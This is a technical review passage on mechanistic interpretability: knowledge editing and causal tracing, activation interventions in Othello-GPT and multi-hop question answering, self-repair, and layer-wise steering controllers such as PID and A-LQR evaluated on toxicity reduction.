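Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing and editing in newer models. These included two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in hidden tokens over several passes instead of generating text from left to right. They used MEMIT to edit 500 facts in every window of four adjacent layers. The best window was layers 1–4 in Llama-3-8B, 7–10 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 4–7 in both diffusion models.

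Across windows, the tracing effect and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early-to-middle layers, while edits worked well over a much wider range. Park and Jo therefore chose their edit layers by trying different ones. They computed the correlations from averages over facts, so the 0.98 does not contradict the result for individual facts in GPT-J.

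Their work also includes a case where edits failed at a suitable layer. In LLaDA, the standard edit produced only 39% of four-token answers, even with a longer search. The search had optimized a vector only for the case where all four tokens were hidden, but the model also has to continue correctly after filling in some of them. Including partly filled answers in the search raised success to 73%, with the same layers and number of optimization steps.

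The wording of a prompt can change the layer that tracing picks. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layers 16, 12 and 20 in three different sentences. This could weaken the link between tracing and paraphrase scores, but it cannot explain the lack of a link between tracing and rewrite scores, because Hase and colleagues traced and edited with the same prompt.

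Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), an editing method tested on several recent models, edits the six adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect peaks at layer 4. Choosing layers this way may work well, but that would not show that tracing was necessary.

### The best case for localization

Defenders of localization can point to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle perceptron could store any fact equally well. This conjecture predicts that edits will succeed at many middle layers, as they do, and tracing could still correctly identify which layers the unedited model uses. Hase and colleagues doubt that layers are so interchangeable. Both papers cite the same 2021 study of BERT, one for the claim that reordering layers does little harm and the other for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great harm.

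Tracing has also been a better guide to which token position to edit than to which layer. Hase and colleagues say it revealed the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average. Park and Jo found that edits also work best there in newer models. In LLaDA-1.5, edits succeeded 95% of the time at the subject's last token and 41% at the token after it. An exception to the match between tracing and editing is DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, where tracing peaked at the subject's first token but editing still worked best at its last.

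The strongest argument for locating a fact is that removing it may require knowing where it is stored, even if overriding it does not. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting personal details of invented people in known weights of two models, with one and seven billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's training data change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups.

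SimNPO, a standard method, suppressed email addresses in the smaller model almost as well as a method that was told which weights to change. But its precision in targeting the right weights was only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. Boglioni and colleagues then briefly trained the models on other people's details and asked for the suppressed addresses again, up to 200 times per person. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licenses.

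This suggests a gap in the Fact Erasure experiment by Hase and colleagues, which measured only whether the true answer became less likely. An edit could pass that test and leave the fact recoverable. But the evidence from planted data is about individual weights, not layers, and the two methods also used different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference. The informed method also started with the correct location, which nobody has on record for facts learned in ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which targeting the weights picked by localization methods did not lead to better unlearning.

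## Interventions that come too late in the computation

A ROME edit fails at GPT-J's last layer because no attention remains to carry it to the next token. Other changes fail with several layers still to run, because the model has already used the information they alter. The clearest evidence comes from small transformers trained on board games, where the experimenter knows the true board position and can work out which moves an edited position should allow.

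### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, each written as a list of squares, to predict legal moves. Its input never included the board, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions in new games were illegal. A nonlinear probe recovered the board from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7% per square at the best layer.

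To test whether the model uses this internal board, Li and colleagues changed the color of one disc. They adjusted the activation at the latest position until the probe classified the disc as the new color, ran the next layer, and repeated this through the last layer. They expected a change at a single layer to fail because later layers would use board information that the change had not affected. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Editing layers 4 to 8 reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce (2.59 to 0.06).

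In one example, the layer right after the first edit restored the disc's original color, and the new color lasted only when the edit was repeated in later layers. The layer could restore the color because the edit changes only the latest token position, so attention can still retrieve the old board state from earlier positions.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) did the same with vector addition. They found that the model represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not by its color. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was about 99% accurate from the middle layers onward. Adding the probe's direction for the desired state at every layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also tried editing different sets of layers, and the predictions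 changed only when they edited enough layers.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, nevertheless got edits at a single layer to work. They took two possible next moves in a game, ran the model on the first, and changed the activation so that a linear probe would decode the board that follows the second. They measured how closely the resulting logits matched those the model gives after the second move. Across 50 games, edits in the middle layers mostly worked, especially early in the game. Edits in the last two layers seemed to have no effect, although probes decoded the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

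These edits may have succeeded at one layer because they replaced the whole board instead of one disc. The measure was also less strict, since logits can move toward the target without producing the right set of legal moves.

Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model finishes computing the board by the middle layers and then works out its next move from it. If so, an edit at layer 7 would change a board that no later layer uses. They also trained a one-layer model, in which a probe could read the board but edits did not change the moves. This is only weak evidence that the model ignores the board, because it can be edited only after its last layer.

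The order of computation seems to change during a game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onward, the logit lens often gave the correct legal moves before the layer where probes first decoded the whole board correctly. The model may have a shortcut for late positions, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But it still uses its board representation then, since editing that representation at every layer reduced the errors after move 30 from 1.99 to 0.11.

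Adding a free vector at the last layer could still make Othello-GPT predict almost any move. For example, the vector could be that move's row of the unembedding. But a vector for the cause of a move, such as "the disc on C4 is mine", comes too late at that layer.

### Converting one game into another

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers the size of Othello-GPT on two games at once. One model learned ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and Iago, which has the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The token that means C4 in Classic might mean F7 in Iago.

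The directions that represent the board in the two games were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03. A suitable rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The model had therefore learned nearly the same representation of the board twice, with one version rotated relative to the other.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation, Ω, to pairs of Classic and Iago activations from all layers and positions. They gave the model a Classic game, applied Ω to the residual stream at one layer, and tested whether the model now predicted the corresponding Iago moves. Their score is

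α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives every move the same probability. D measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A perfect prediction scores 1, random guessing scores 0, and confident mistakes give negative scores.

Without the rotation Ω, the model scored −2.9 on the Iago moves, as expected of a model playing Classic. Applying Ω at any one of layers 1 to 7 gave nearly perfect play throughout the game. At layer 8, the score was high for the first prediction but fell as the game went on.

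Chawla and colleagues explain this by the computation that remains after the rotation. After a rotation at layer 7 or below, the remaining layers process the position as an Iago game. After a rotation at layer 8, just the unembedding remains, so the rotation can only relabel an output the model has already computed for a Classic game. They argue that relabeling is enough for the first move but not for later moves, when the activation contains more information about the state of the game.

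This explanation seems incomplete, because the task requires only relabeling. The same squares are legal in both games, so a correct Classic prediction becomes a correct Iago prediction if each square's score moves to its Iago token. With 66 tokens and 512 dimensions, some matrix applied just before the unembedding can almost certainly do this exactly. The conversion is therefore still possible at layer 8, even though that is too late for Ω.

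Consistent with this reading, Chawla and colleagues caution that later layers have more specialized representations, so a rotation fitted to all layers together suits layer 8 less well than the early and middle layers. But a poor fit alone does not explain why the score falls during the game. Fitting a separate rotation to layer 8 would help distinguish the two explanations.

Applying Ω at one layer was also enough, whereas changing a single disc required interventions at several. If the rotation covers every position, later layers have no unrotated activations from which to restore the Classic version.

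### Steering which rules the model applies

Two other models each learned Classic and a second game with different rules. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. Many opening sequences are legal in both of a model's games, so the moves don't determine which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues added a vector pointing from Classic to the other game on such sequences, one layer at a time.

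| | Classic and NoMidFlip | Classic and DelFlank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers where steering worked | 5 | 2 and 3 |
| Layers with little or no effect | 1–4 and 6–8 | 5 |
| Change in how well a probe reads the other game's board | Negligible | From 67% to 77% after steering at layer 2 |

Intervening at layer 5 works in one model but is too late in the other, apparently because the models differ in how long they keep track of both possibilities. Classic and NoMidFlip games often stay indistinguishable for many moves, so a model must track both to predict well. In the Classic and NoMidFlip model, the layer-4 perceptron writes most of the signal about which game is in progress, mainly on squares where the two games disagree, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on.

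In layers 5 to 8, a probe could read the likely game with about 90% accuracy, but steering had little effect after layer 5. This is another case where a concept is easy to read in layers that are too late for changing it to be useful. Steering also failed in layers 1 to 4, but that failure is harder to interpret. Probes there did no better than a baseline given only the list of moves, so the vectors taken from them may have been poor.

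Classic and DelFlank separate much sooner. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be legal in both games at move 5, 19 at move 10, and no more than one after move 12. Training therefore gives the model almost no reward for representing the possibility that a longer ambiguous game is DelFlank, and the model settles on Classic early. By layer 5, probes read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering at layers 2 and 3 moved predictions toward DelFlank by about 0.75 of the maximum early in the game, but only 0.3 by move 30. Steering also partly restored the DelFlank board, presumably because later layers could still compute it.

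Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, so another training run might shift these layers by one or two. But the difference between the two pairs is large for an eight-layer model, and the training data could plausibly explain it.

### Two-step questions

Large language models can also reach an intermediate result too late to use it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this prompt, a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. The experiments covered six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

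Biran and colleagues located the two steps by copying activations into another prompt that leads the model to describe whichever entity an activation represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, when the model answered correctly, the performer first appeared at the last token of "Imagine" after about 8 layers on average. The spouse first appeared at the end of the prompt after about 17 layers. These averages cover only the cases where the method found the entity, 49% for the performer and 71% for the spouse.

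They then examined questions that a model answered wrongly although it knew both facts separately. One possible reason is that the model identifies John Lennon only after it has passed the layers that could have retrieved his wife's name. To test this, they copied the activation from a later layer to the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue. In this method, which they call back-patching, the activation from layer 20 might replace the one at layer 5, giving the model 15 extra layers of computation.

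The table shows the share of wrong answers that back-patching corrected.

| Model | Patch at the last token of "Imagine" | Patch at the end of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching keeps the vector fixed while changing the layer, whereas most layer sweeps change both. The same activation leads to a wrong answer from its original layer and to the right one from an earlier layer, so the change in outcome must come from where the activation enters the computation.

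However, these percentages are generous, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 combinations, so some successes could be luck. Trying the same number of random changes of similar size would show how often that happens. Biran and colleagues also say that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. They say that having the model write out its reasoning would probably work far better.

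The pattern of successful layers supports their explanation more than the totals do. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the end of the prompt worked best from high to low layers, and patches at "Imagine" never worked when they went into a high layer. The timing of the first step is less consistent. The performer appeared later in wrong answers than in correct answers in four of the six models (by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B) and slightly earlier in the other two. A late first step is therefore unlikely to explain every failure.

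### Changing the question or the answer

The deadline for an intervention also depends on its position in the text. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is" with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. At each layer, they tried two ways of changing the answer from July to August:

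- At the token "March", they added the difference between the mean activations for "April" and "March".
- At the last token, they added the difference between the mean activations for prompts that the model answers with "August" and with "July".

In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, vectors that changed the starting month moved the logits toward August more than vectors that changed the answer. In the last third, the vectors that changed the answer had the larger effect. The switch was sharp, and it also appeared when vectors changed the number of months instead of the starting month, and in similar tasks with weekdays and clock times.

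The architecture explains much of this. As with "France" in the earlier example, changing "March" has no effect once attention has copied the month to the last token. In the early layers, the last token has received little information about the answer, so the difference between the "August" and "July" prompts at that token contains little that could produce August.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested language models trained to play a board game, using 100 pairs of positions with different best moves. It copied the activation at the answer position from one board to the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the source board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the patch and 12 with an activation from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, probably because the relevant information had not reached the answer position by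 then. The result therefore doesn't show that late intervention is better in general. Patching the tokens that describe the board might well have worked best in early layers, as changing "March" did.

Intervening at late layers can degrade the text even when the effect is strong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), steering at layers 5 and 10 made a model approach a task more analytically, while steering at layers 15 and 20 tended to produce malformed text. The evidence consists of example outputs. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), which measured shifts in a jealousy score, instead found the strongest effects in the middle-to-late layers of most models.

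### When later layers use an early change

A vector introduced at an early layer may take effect much later. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) illustrate this with two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they flipped this bit in the activation of the token that records it, without changing the token itself.

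The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of test cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. Keeping the edit but changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit had not just pushed the model toward one answer. In the first version, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next state, removed 94% of the effect. Flipping the bit above layer 22 would therefore probably come too late, even though the token's activation would still contain it.

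The second experiment used ordinary word tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish. Shih and colleagues gave the model ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the last token's activation with the one from a prompt with correct examples. Replacing it at only one early layer (block 7 in Qwen, block 8 in Llama) had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones, probably because later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples in the prompt.

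A steering vector made by averaging attention-head outputs from prompts with correct examples did work from the same single layer. It achieved 54% of the full effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But it was 77 times as long as the normal difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and it had almost no effect when shortened to the length of that difference.

To find out when the model uses this vector, they added it at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. The effect survived only when the subtraction came late in the network. If the next few layers had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect would have largely survived early subtraction too. The late layers were apparently still responding to the vector itself, or to something that depended on its continued presence. Adding the vector at layer 8 may work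 simply because that is early enough for it to be present when later layers use it, so success there is weak evidence that the important computation happens near layer 8.

### Effects on later tokens

The deadline described so far applies to the next token or a short answer. In a longer text, a vector added at any layer but the last can also affect later positions through the stored keys and values. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how much models use this route.

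The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten school math problems. They skipped one layer at a time by passing its input on unchanged, and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. To isolate the effect on later tokens, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the changes only after that position.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model substantially changed the computation at later tokens, while skipping one in the second half changed it very little, except for a few layers at the top. They used the largest change across positions and prompts, not the average, so they would probably have noticed a strong effect that occurred only occasionally. The predictions for later tokens followed the same pattern.

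Skipping upper layers changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping lower layers did. From around the middle of the network, the logit lens predictions also began to match the final prediction more closely. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the current prediction and computes little that later tokens reuse.

If so, a vector added once in the upper half of the layers, say at the last token of the prompt, may change the next word but have little direct influence on the rest of the answer. It can still have a large indirect influence if the new word changes the text that follows, as with the openings "To" and "Step", which a last-layer vector made more likely in reasoning models. To keep a late intervention active, the experimenter would usually have to repeat it at every generated token. A vector added in the lower half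 is more likely to influence later tokens directly, because the model normally passes information to them from those layers.

The cutoff is not at the halfway point in every model. Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but the effect was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, layers began to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40, and almost everything computed before then seemed to matter. A single intervention in that model might therefore affect later tokens from a deeper layer than in Llama.

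### Why skipping a layer is weaker evidence than adding a vector

If a layer turns h into h + f(h), skipping it has the same effect as adding the vector −f(h) to its output. Skipping the layer therefore tests only one vector in V, the set of allowed vectors, and a small effect from that vector is poor evidence about the effects of the others.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half also add much shorter vectors, relative to the length of the stream, than those in the first half, again except for the last few. If a layer adds a vector 4% as long as the stream, skipping it is a 4% change. Raj's test at seven depths used vectors five times that long, and the weakest ones that Kortukov and colleagues tried were more than twelve times that long. The contrast between the two halves may therefore be partly due to the size of the change, and not only to how much later tokens depend on it.

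Whether a late intervention affects later tokens also depends on the steering vector's direction. Attention at later positions can respond to a steering vector even if it picks up little of the layer's usual output, which may help only with the current prediction. The vectors that Subramani and colleagues found for whole sentences worked almost perfectly when added only at the first position, even after the eighth of GPT-2's twelve layers (layer 7, counting from 0). GPT-2 is far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, and an optimizer chose the vectors for this purpose, but the result shows that upper layers can pass a lot of information to later tokens, even if they rarely do so in normal use.

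Csordás and colleagues also made a larger change, replacing the whole stream at one token with an average activation, which removes the information specific to that token. In simple arithmetic problems, this affected the answer up to about the middle of the Llama models and very little after that. Because the change was large, its small effect in the upper half is better evidence that the necessary information had already moved to later tokens. But the average activation was chosen to be uninformative, so the experiment does not test whether new information from a steering vector would still affect later tokens.

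## How later layers weaken an intervention, and steering at several layers

A vector added at an early layer passes through more later layers, which can use it or cancel it. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues found that an edited disc could revert at the next layer unless they repeated the edit. In a related effect called self-repair, later layers of a language model can compensate when a researcher removes part of its computation. Self-repair makes it harder to change behavior by intervening at an early layer, and one remedy is to intervene at several layers.

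### Self-repair after a removal

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured the importance of each layer's attention on 1,209 factual prompts in two ways. The direct effect is how much the attention output itself adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the output with one from a different prompt and let the later layers run as usual.

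For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing an attention layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large if later layers only built on what the attention layer wrote. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that adds 2 to the top logit would lower that logit by only about 0.6.

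Part of the compensation came from another attention layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the same token's logit. The rest came from late perceptrons, which normally push the top token's logit down and did so less once the attention output was gone. On average, the compensation was incomplete at every layer past the 13th.

These figures cover only direct contributions to one logit. Early layers contribute almost nothing directly because they influence the output through later layers, so the method can't measure how much of an early change those later layers repair.

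Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and tested the models on ordinary pretraining text instead of factual prompts. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

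One of the mechanisms they identified doesn't involve any later attention or perceptron. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains counts for more. The logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

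Suppose the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Without rescaling it would have fallen by 0.5, so a 2% change in length repairs more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when the head is removed. These neurons vary between prompts.

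### Counterweights that were already there

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair is mostly a fixed relationship between components, already active in the undamaged model, rather than a reaction to damage. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

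Instead of deleting the core, they varied its activation in steps, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. A dose λ of +1 leaves the core at its normal activation, −1 gives it the activation from the opposite statement, and 0 puts it halfway between the two. They then measured how much each of 81 downstream directions (mostly single neurons) contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution depended reliably on the dose and roughly followed a straight line:

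E(λ) = own + γλ

γ measures how strongly the direction depends on the core, and "own" is the direction's contribution at the halfway point. In 52 of the 68 cases γ was negative, and Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights. A counterweight with own = 0 and γ = −1 contributes −1 in the normal model, 0 at the halfway point, and +1 after a full swap. Someone who compared only the normal model with the full swap might conclude that the direction had switched on to repair the damage, although its response to the core never changed.

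An ordinary deletion is also a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. If the core's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, twice as far from the halfway point between the two as a full swap. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8, the same deletion is a dose of −10. The dose therefore varies from prompt to prompt, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

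Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range. This is evidence against neurons that respond only after the damage passes some threshold, but it doesn't prove that the response is exactly linear, because many smooth curves look nearly straight over a moderate range. The response leveled off beyond a full swap.

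The evidence comes mainly from one task at one token position, and most of the downstream directions were chosen because their outputs favor or suppress words about truth. In an older test, where GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false task. This is consistent with the 30% estimate because removing a head usually shortens the stream, while swapping one activation for another may not.

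Steering would be easier if later layers cancelled a fixed fraction of an intervention than if they actively repaired its effects. If they always cancel 70% of a steering vector's effect, making the vector about 3.3 times as long restores the intended effect. The behavior stays reachable unless the longer vector exceeds the size limit or makes the text incoherent.

### A steering effect that faded

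Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed a steering vector's effect from layer to layer. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy, sad or angry the story was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations. They then steered with the weights of the happiness probe and measured the effect with the probes at later layers.

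Steering at layer 8 alone had an effect at that layer, but the effect vanished within a few layers and the model's ratings did not change. Steering at every layer from 7 to 14 had an effect that lasted to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, which is plausible, but a vector can also remain in the residual stream while the later probes, which have different weights, no longer detect it. Measuring the stream's component along the original vector at each later layer would separate the two explanations. Steering at eight layers also adds a much larger total change than steering at one, so a fair comparison would include steering at one layer with a vector about eight times as long.

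The choice of vector clearly mattered, since difference-of-means vectors changed the ratings when applied at a single layer, without this problem. The failure at layer 8 is therefore poor evidence that one layer is not enough. It also fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for a probe is often weak for steering.

### Returning to the question during an answer

Over a longer text, a model can also recover from steering by using the words it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward something irrelevant at every generated token. They set the steering strength so that a first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

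In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a steering vector pushed it toward the topic of body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering was still on. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved by doing so in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved this way in less than 1% of answers. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Size may explain the difference, but McKenzie and colleagues also steered the large model at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%. They counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any gradual return to the subject.

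Reading irrelevant text is enough to make the model restart its answer, so a restart doesn't show that the model detects the foreign vector in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the unsteered model the openings of steered answers that had later recovered, as the start of its own answer. The vector makes recovery harder. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, against about 50% under steering.

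McKenzie and colleagues also examined what keeps the answer on the subject after a restart. They scored continuations written under steering after three kinds of text:

| Text before the continuation | Relevance score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.7 |
| A relevant passage of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

A relevant passage accounts for about half of the improvement, and the paper leaves open whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism. Part of it may simply be a selection effect, because the 447 episodes were ones in which the second attempt had improved, which favors the last row.

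Zeroing 26 sparse-autoencoder features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not lower it. So internal features contribute to restarts, even though the written text can also trigger restarts. But most steered answers never recovered explicitly, and all the steering was at one layer. The study shows that an effect on the first sentences need not last for the whole answer, but it does not show that the model can resist steering in general.

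### Correcting the activation at every layer

If later layers undo part of a change, the controller can measure what is left and correct it again. LiSeCo, the method in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024), does this with a toxicity probe at every layer. When a probe's reading passes a threshold, LiSeCo makes the smallest sufficient correction, as does the controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe.

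LiSeCo simplifies a harder problem, which is to find the pushes with the smallest total squared length that keep every layer's probe below the threshold, accounting for how each push changes later layers. The layers are too nonlinear for an exact solution, and even an approximate one would require gradients during generation. LiSeCo therefore treats each layer separately, so it may push at layer 10 even when layer 11 would have removed the toxic reading anyway. Its guarantee covers only the probes' outputs, and a probe can detect a copy of a concept that later layers don't use.

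*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* instead uses the PID controller, a standard tool in industrial control. The error at a layer is the difference between the mean activations for prompts with the desired property and for the prompts to be steered. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this error, so it is a proportional controller, the P in PID.

Proportional control leaves a permanent error when a disturbance keeps pushing the other way. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the error and the controller then removes half of the total. An error of 2 falls to 1, then returns to 2 at the next layer, and the cycle repeats. The integral term (I) adds up the errors from earlier layers, so the correction keeps growing until it cancels the disturbance. The correction tends to overshoot, and the derivative term (D) reduces the overshoot by responding to how fast the error is changing.

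The paper illustrates the three terms on Qwen2.5-3B and on a randomly initialized network with 150 layers. With P alone, the error settled above zero. With P and I, the error went well past zero before returning, and with all three terms it overshot much less. A controller has far more layers in which to settle in a 150-layer network than in most language models.

When PID steering computes its vectors in sequence, it applies the vectors for earlier layers before measuring the error at the next one. If a layer cancels part of the earlier steering, the next measurement includes the missing part. But these measurements are averaged over training prompts in advance, so a new prompt gets the same vectors even if the later layers behave differently on it.

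### Planning across layers with A-LQR

A controller can also take into account what later layers will do to a push before making it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, adapt the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a method that goes back to Kalman. Their version, A-LQR, adds a vector u(k) to the output of every layer k at the last token. Near a reference activation, each steered layer is approximately linear:

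δ(k+1) ≈ Aₖ δ(k) + u(k)

where δ is the deviation from the reference and Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian, computed at the average activation on prompts with the desired property. The controller minimizes a quadratic cost,

δ(T)ᵀ Q_T δ(T) + Σ [ δ(k)ᵀ Qₖ δ(k) + u(k)ᵀ Rₖ u(k) ]

The Q matrices set the penalty for missing the target at each layer, and the R matrices set the penalty for long pushes. LQR solves this by working backward from the last layer, which yields a gain matrix Kₖ for each layer. The added vector is then

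u(k) = (β\*ₖ − vₖ · h(k)) Kₖ vₖ

Here vₖ is the difference-of-means direction, scaled to length 1, and β\*ₖ is the desired value along it. The term in parentheses is the current error, so the size of the push depends on the prompt and on how earlier layers changed previous pushes. The gain Kₖ accounts for what later layers will do.

A one-dimensional example shows how planning changes the choice of layer. Suppose a controller can push before and after one layer, and it minimizes the square of the final deviation plus the squares of the two pushes. The early push should be three times as long as the late one if the layer triples deviations, and a tenth as long if the layer shrinks them to a tenth. A-LQR makes this trade-off over all layers and directions at once, so it avoids pushing in directions that later layers would erase.

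The method computes the gains once and reuses them for every token, so it needs the Jacobians to be similar from prompt to prompt. Skifstad and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B by comparing 50 Jacobians per layer. They measured the similarity of the output directions that each Jacobian amplifies most, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same subject, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

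The linear model is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where steering often works best. Similar Jacobians also do not guarantee that the approximation holds for a large push. Skifstad and colleagues derive a bound on the tracking error. Ten test runs stayed within it, but the researchers had estimated its constants from runs of the same kind.

The main test used 1,000 prompts that tend to lead to toxic continuations, repeated five times. "PID" is the method with vectors computed in advance. "Setpoint-PID" is a version by Skifstad and colleagues that measures the error on the current prompt, as A-LQR does, but does not use Jacobians.

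| Model | Toxic, unsteered | PID | Setpoint-PID | A-LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | not reported | 0.28% | 0.22% |

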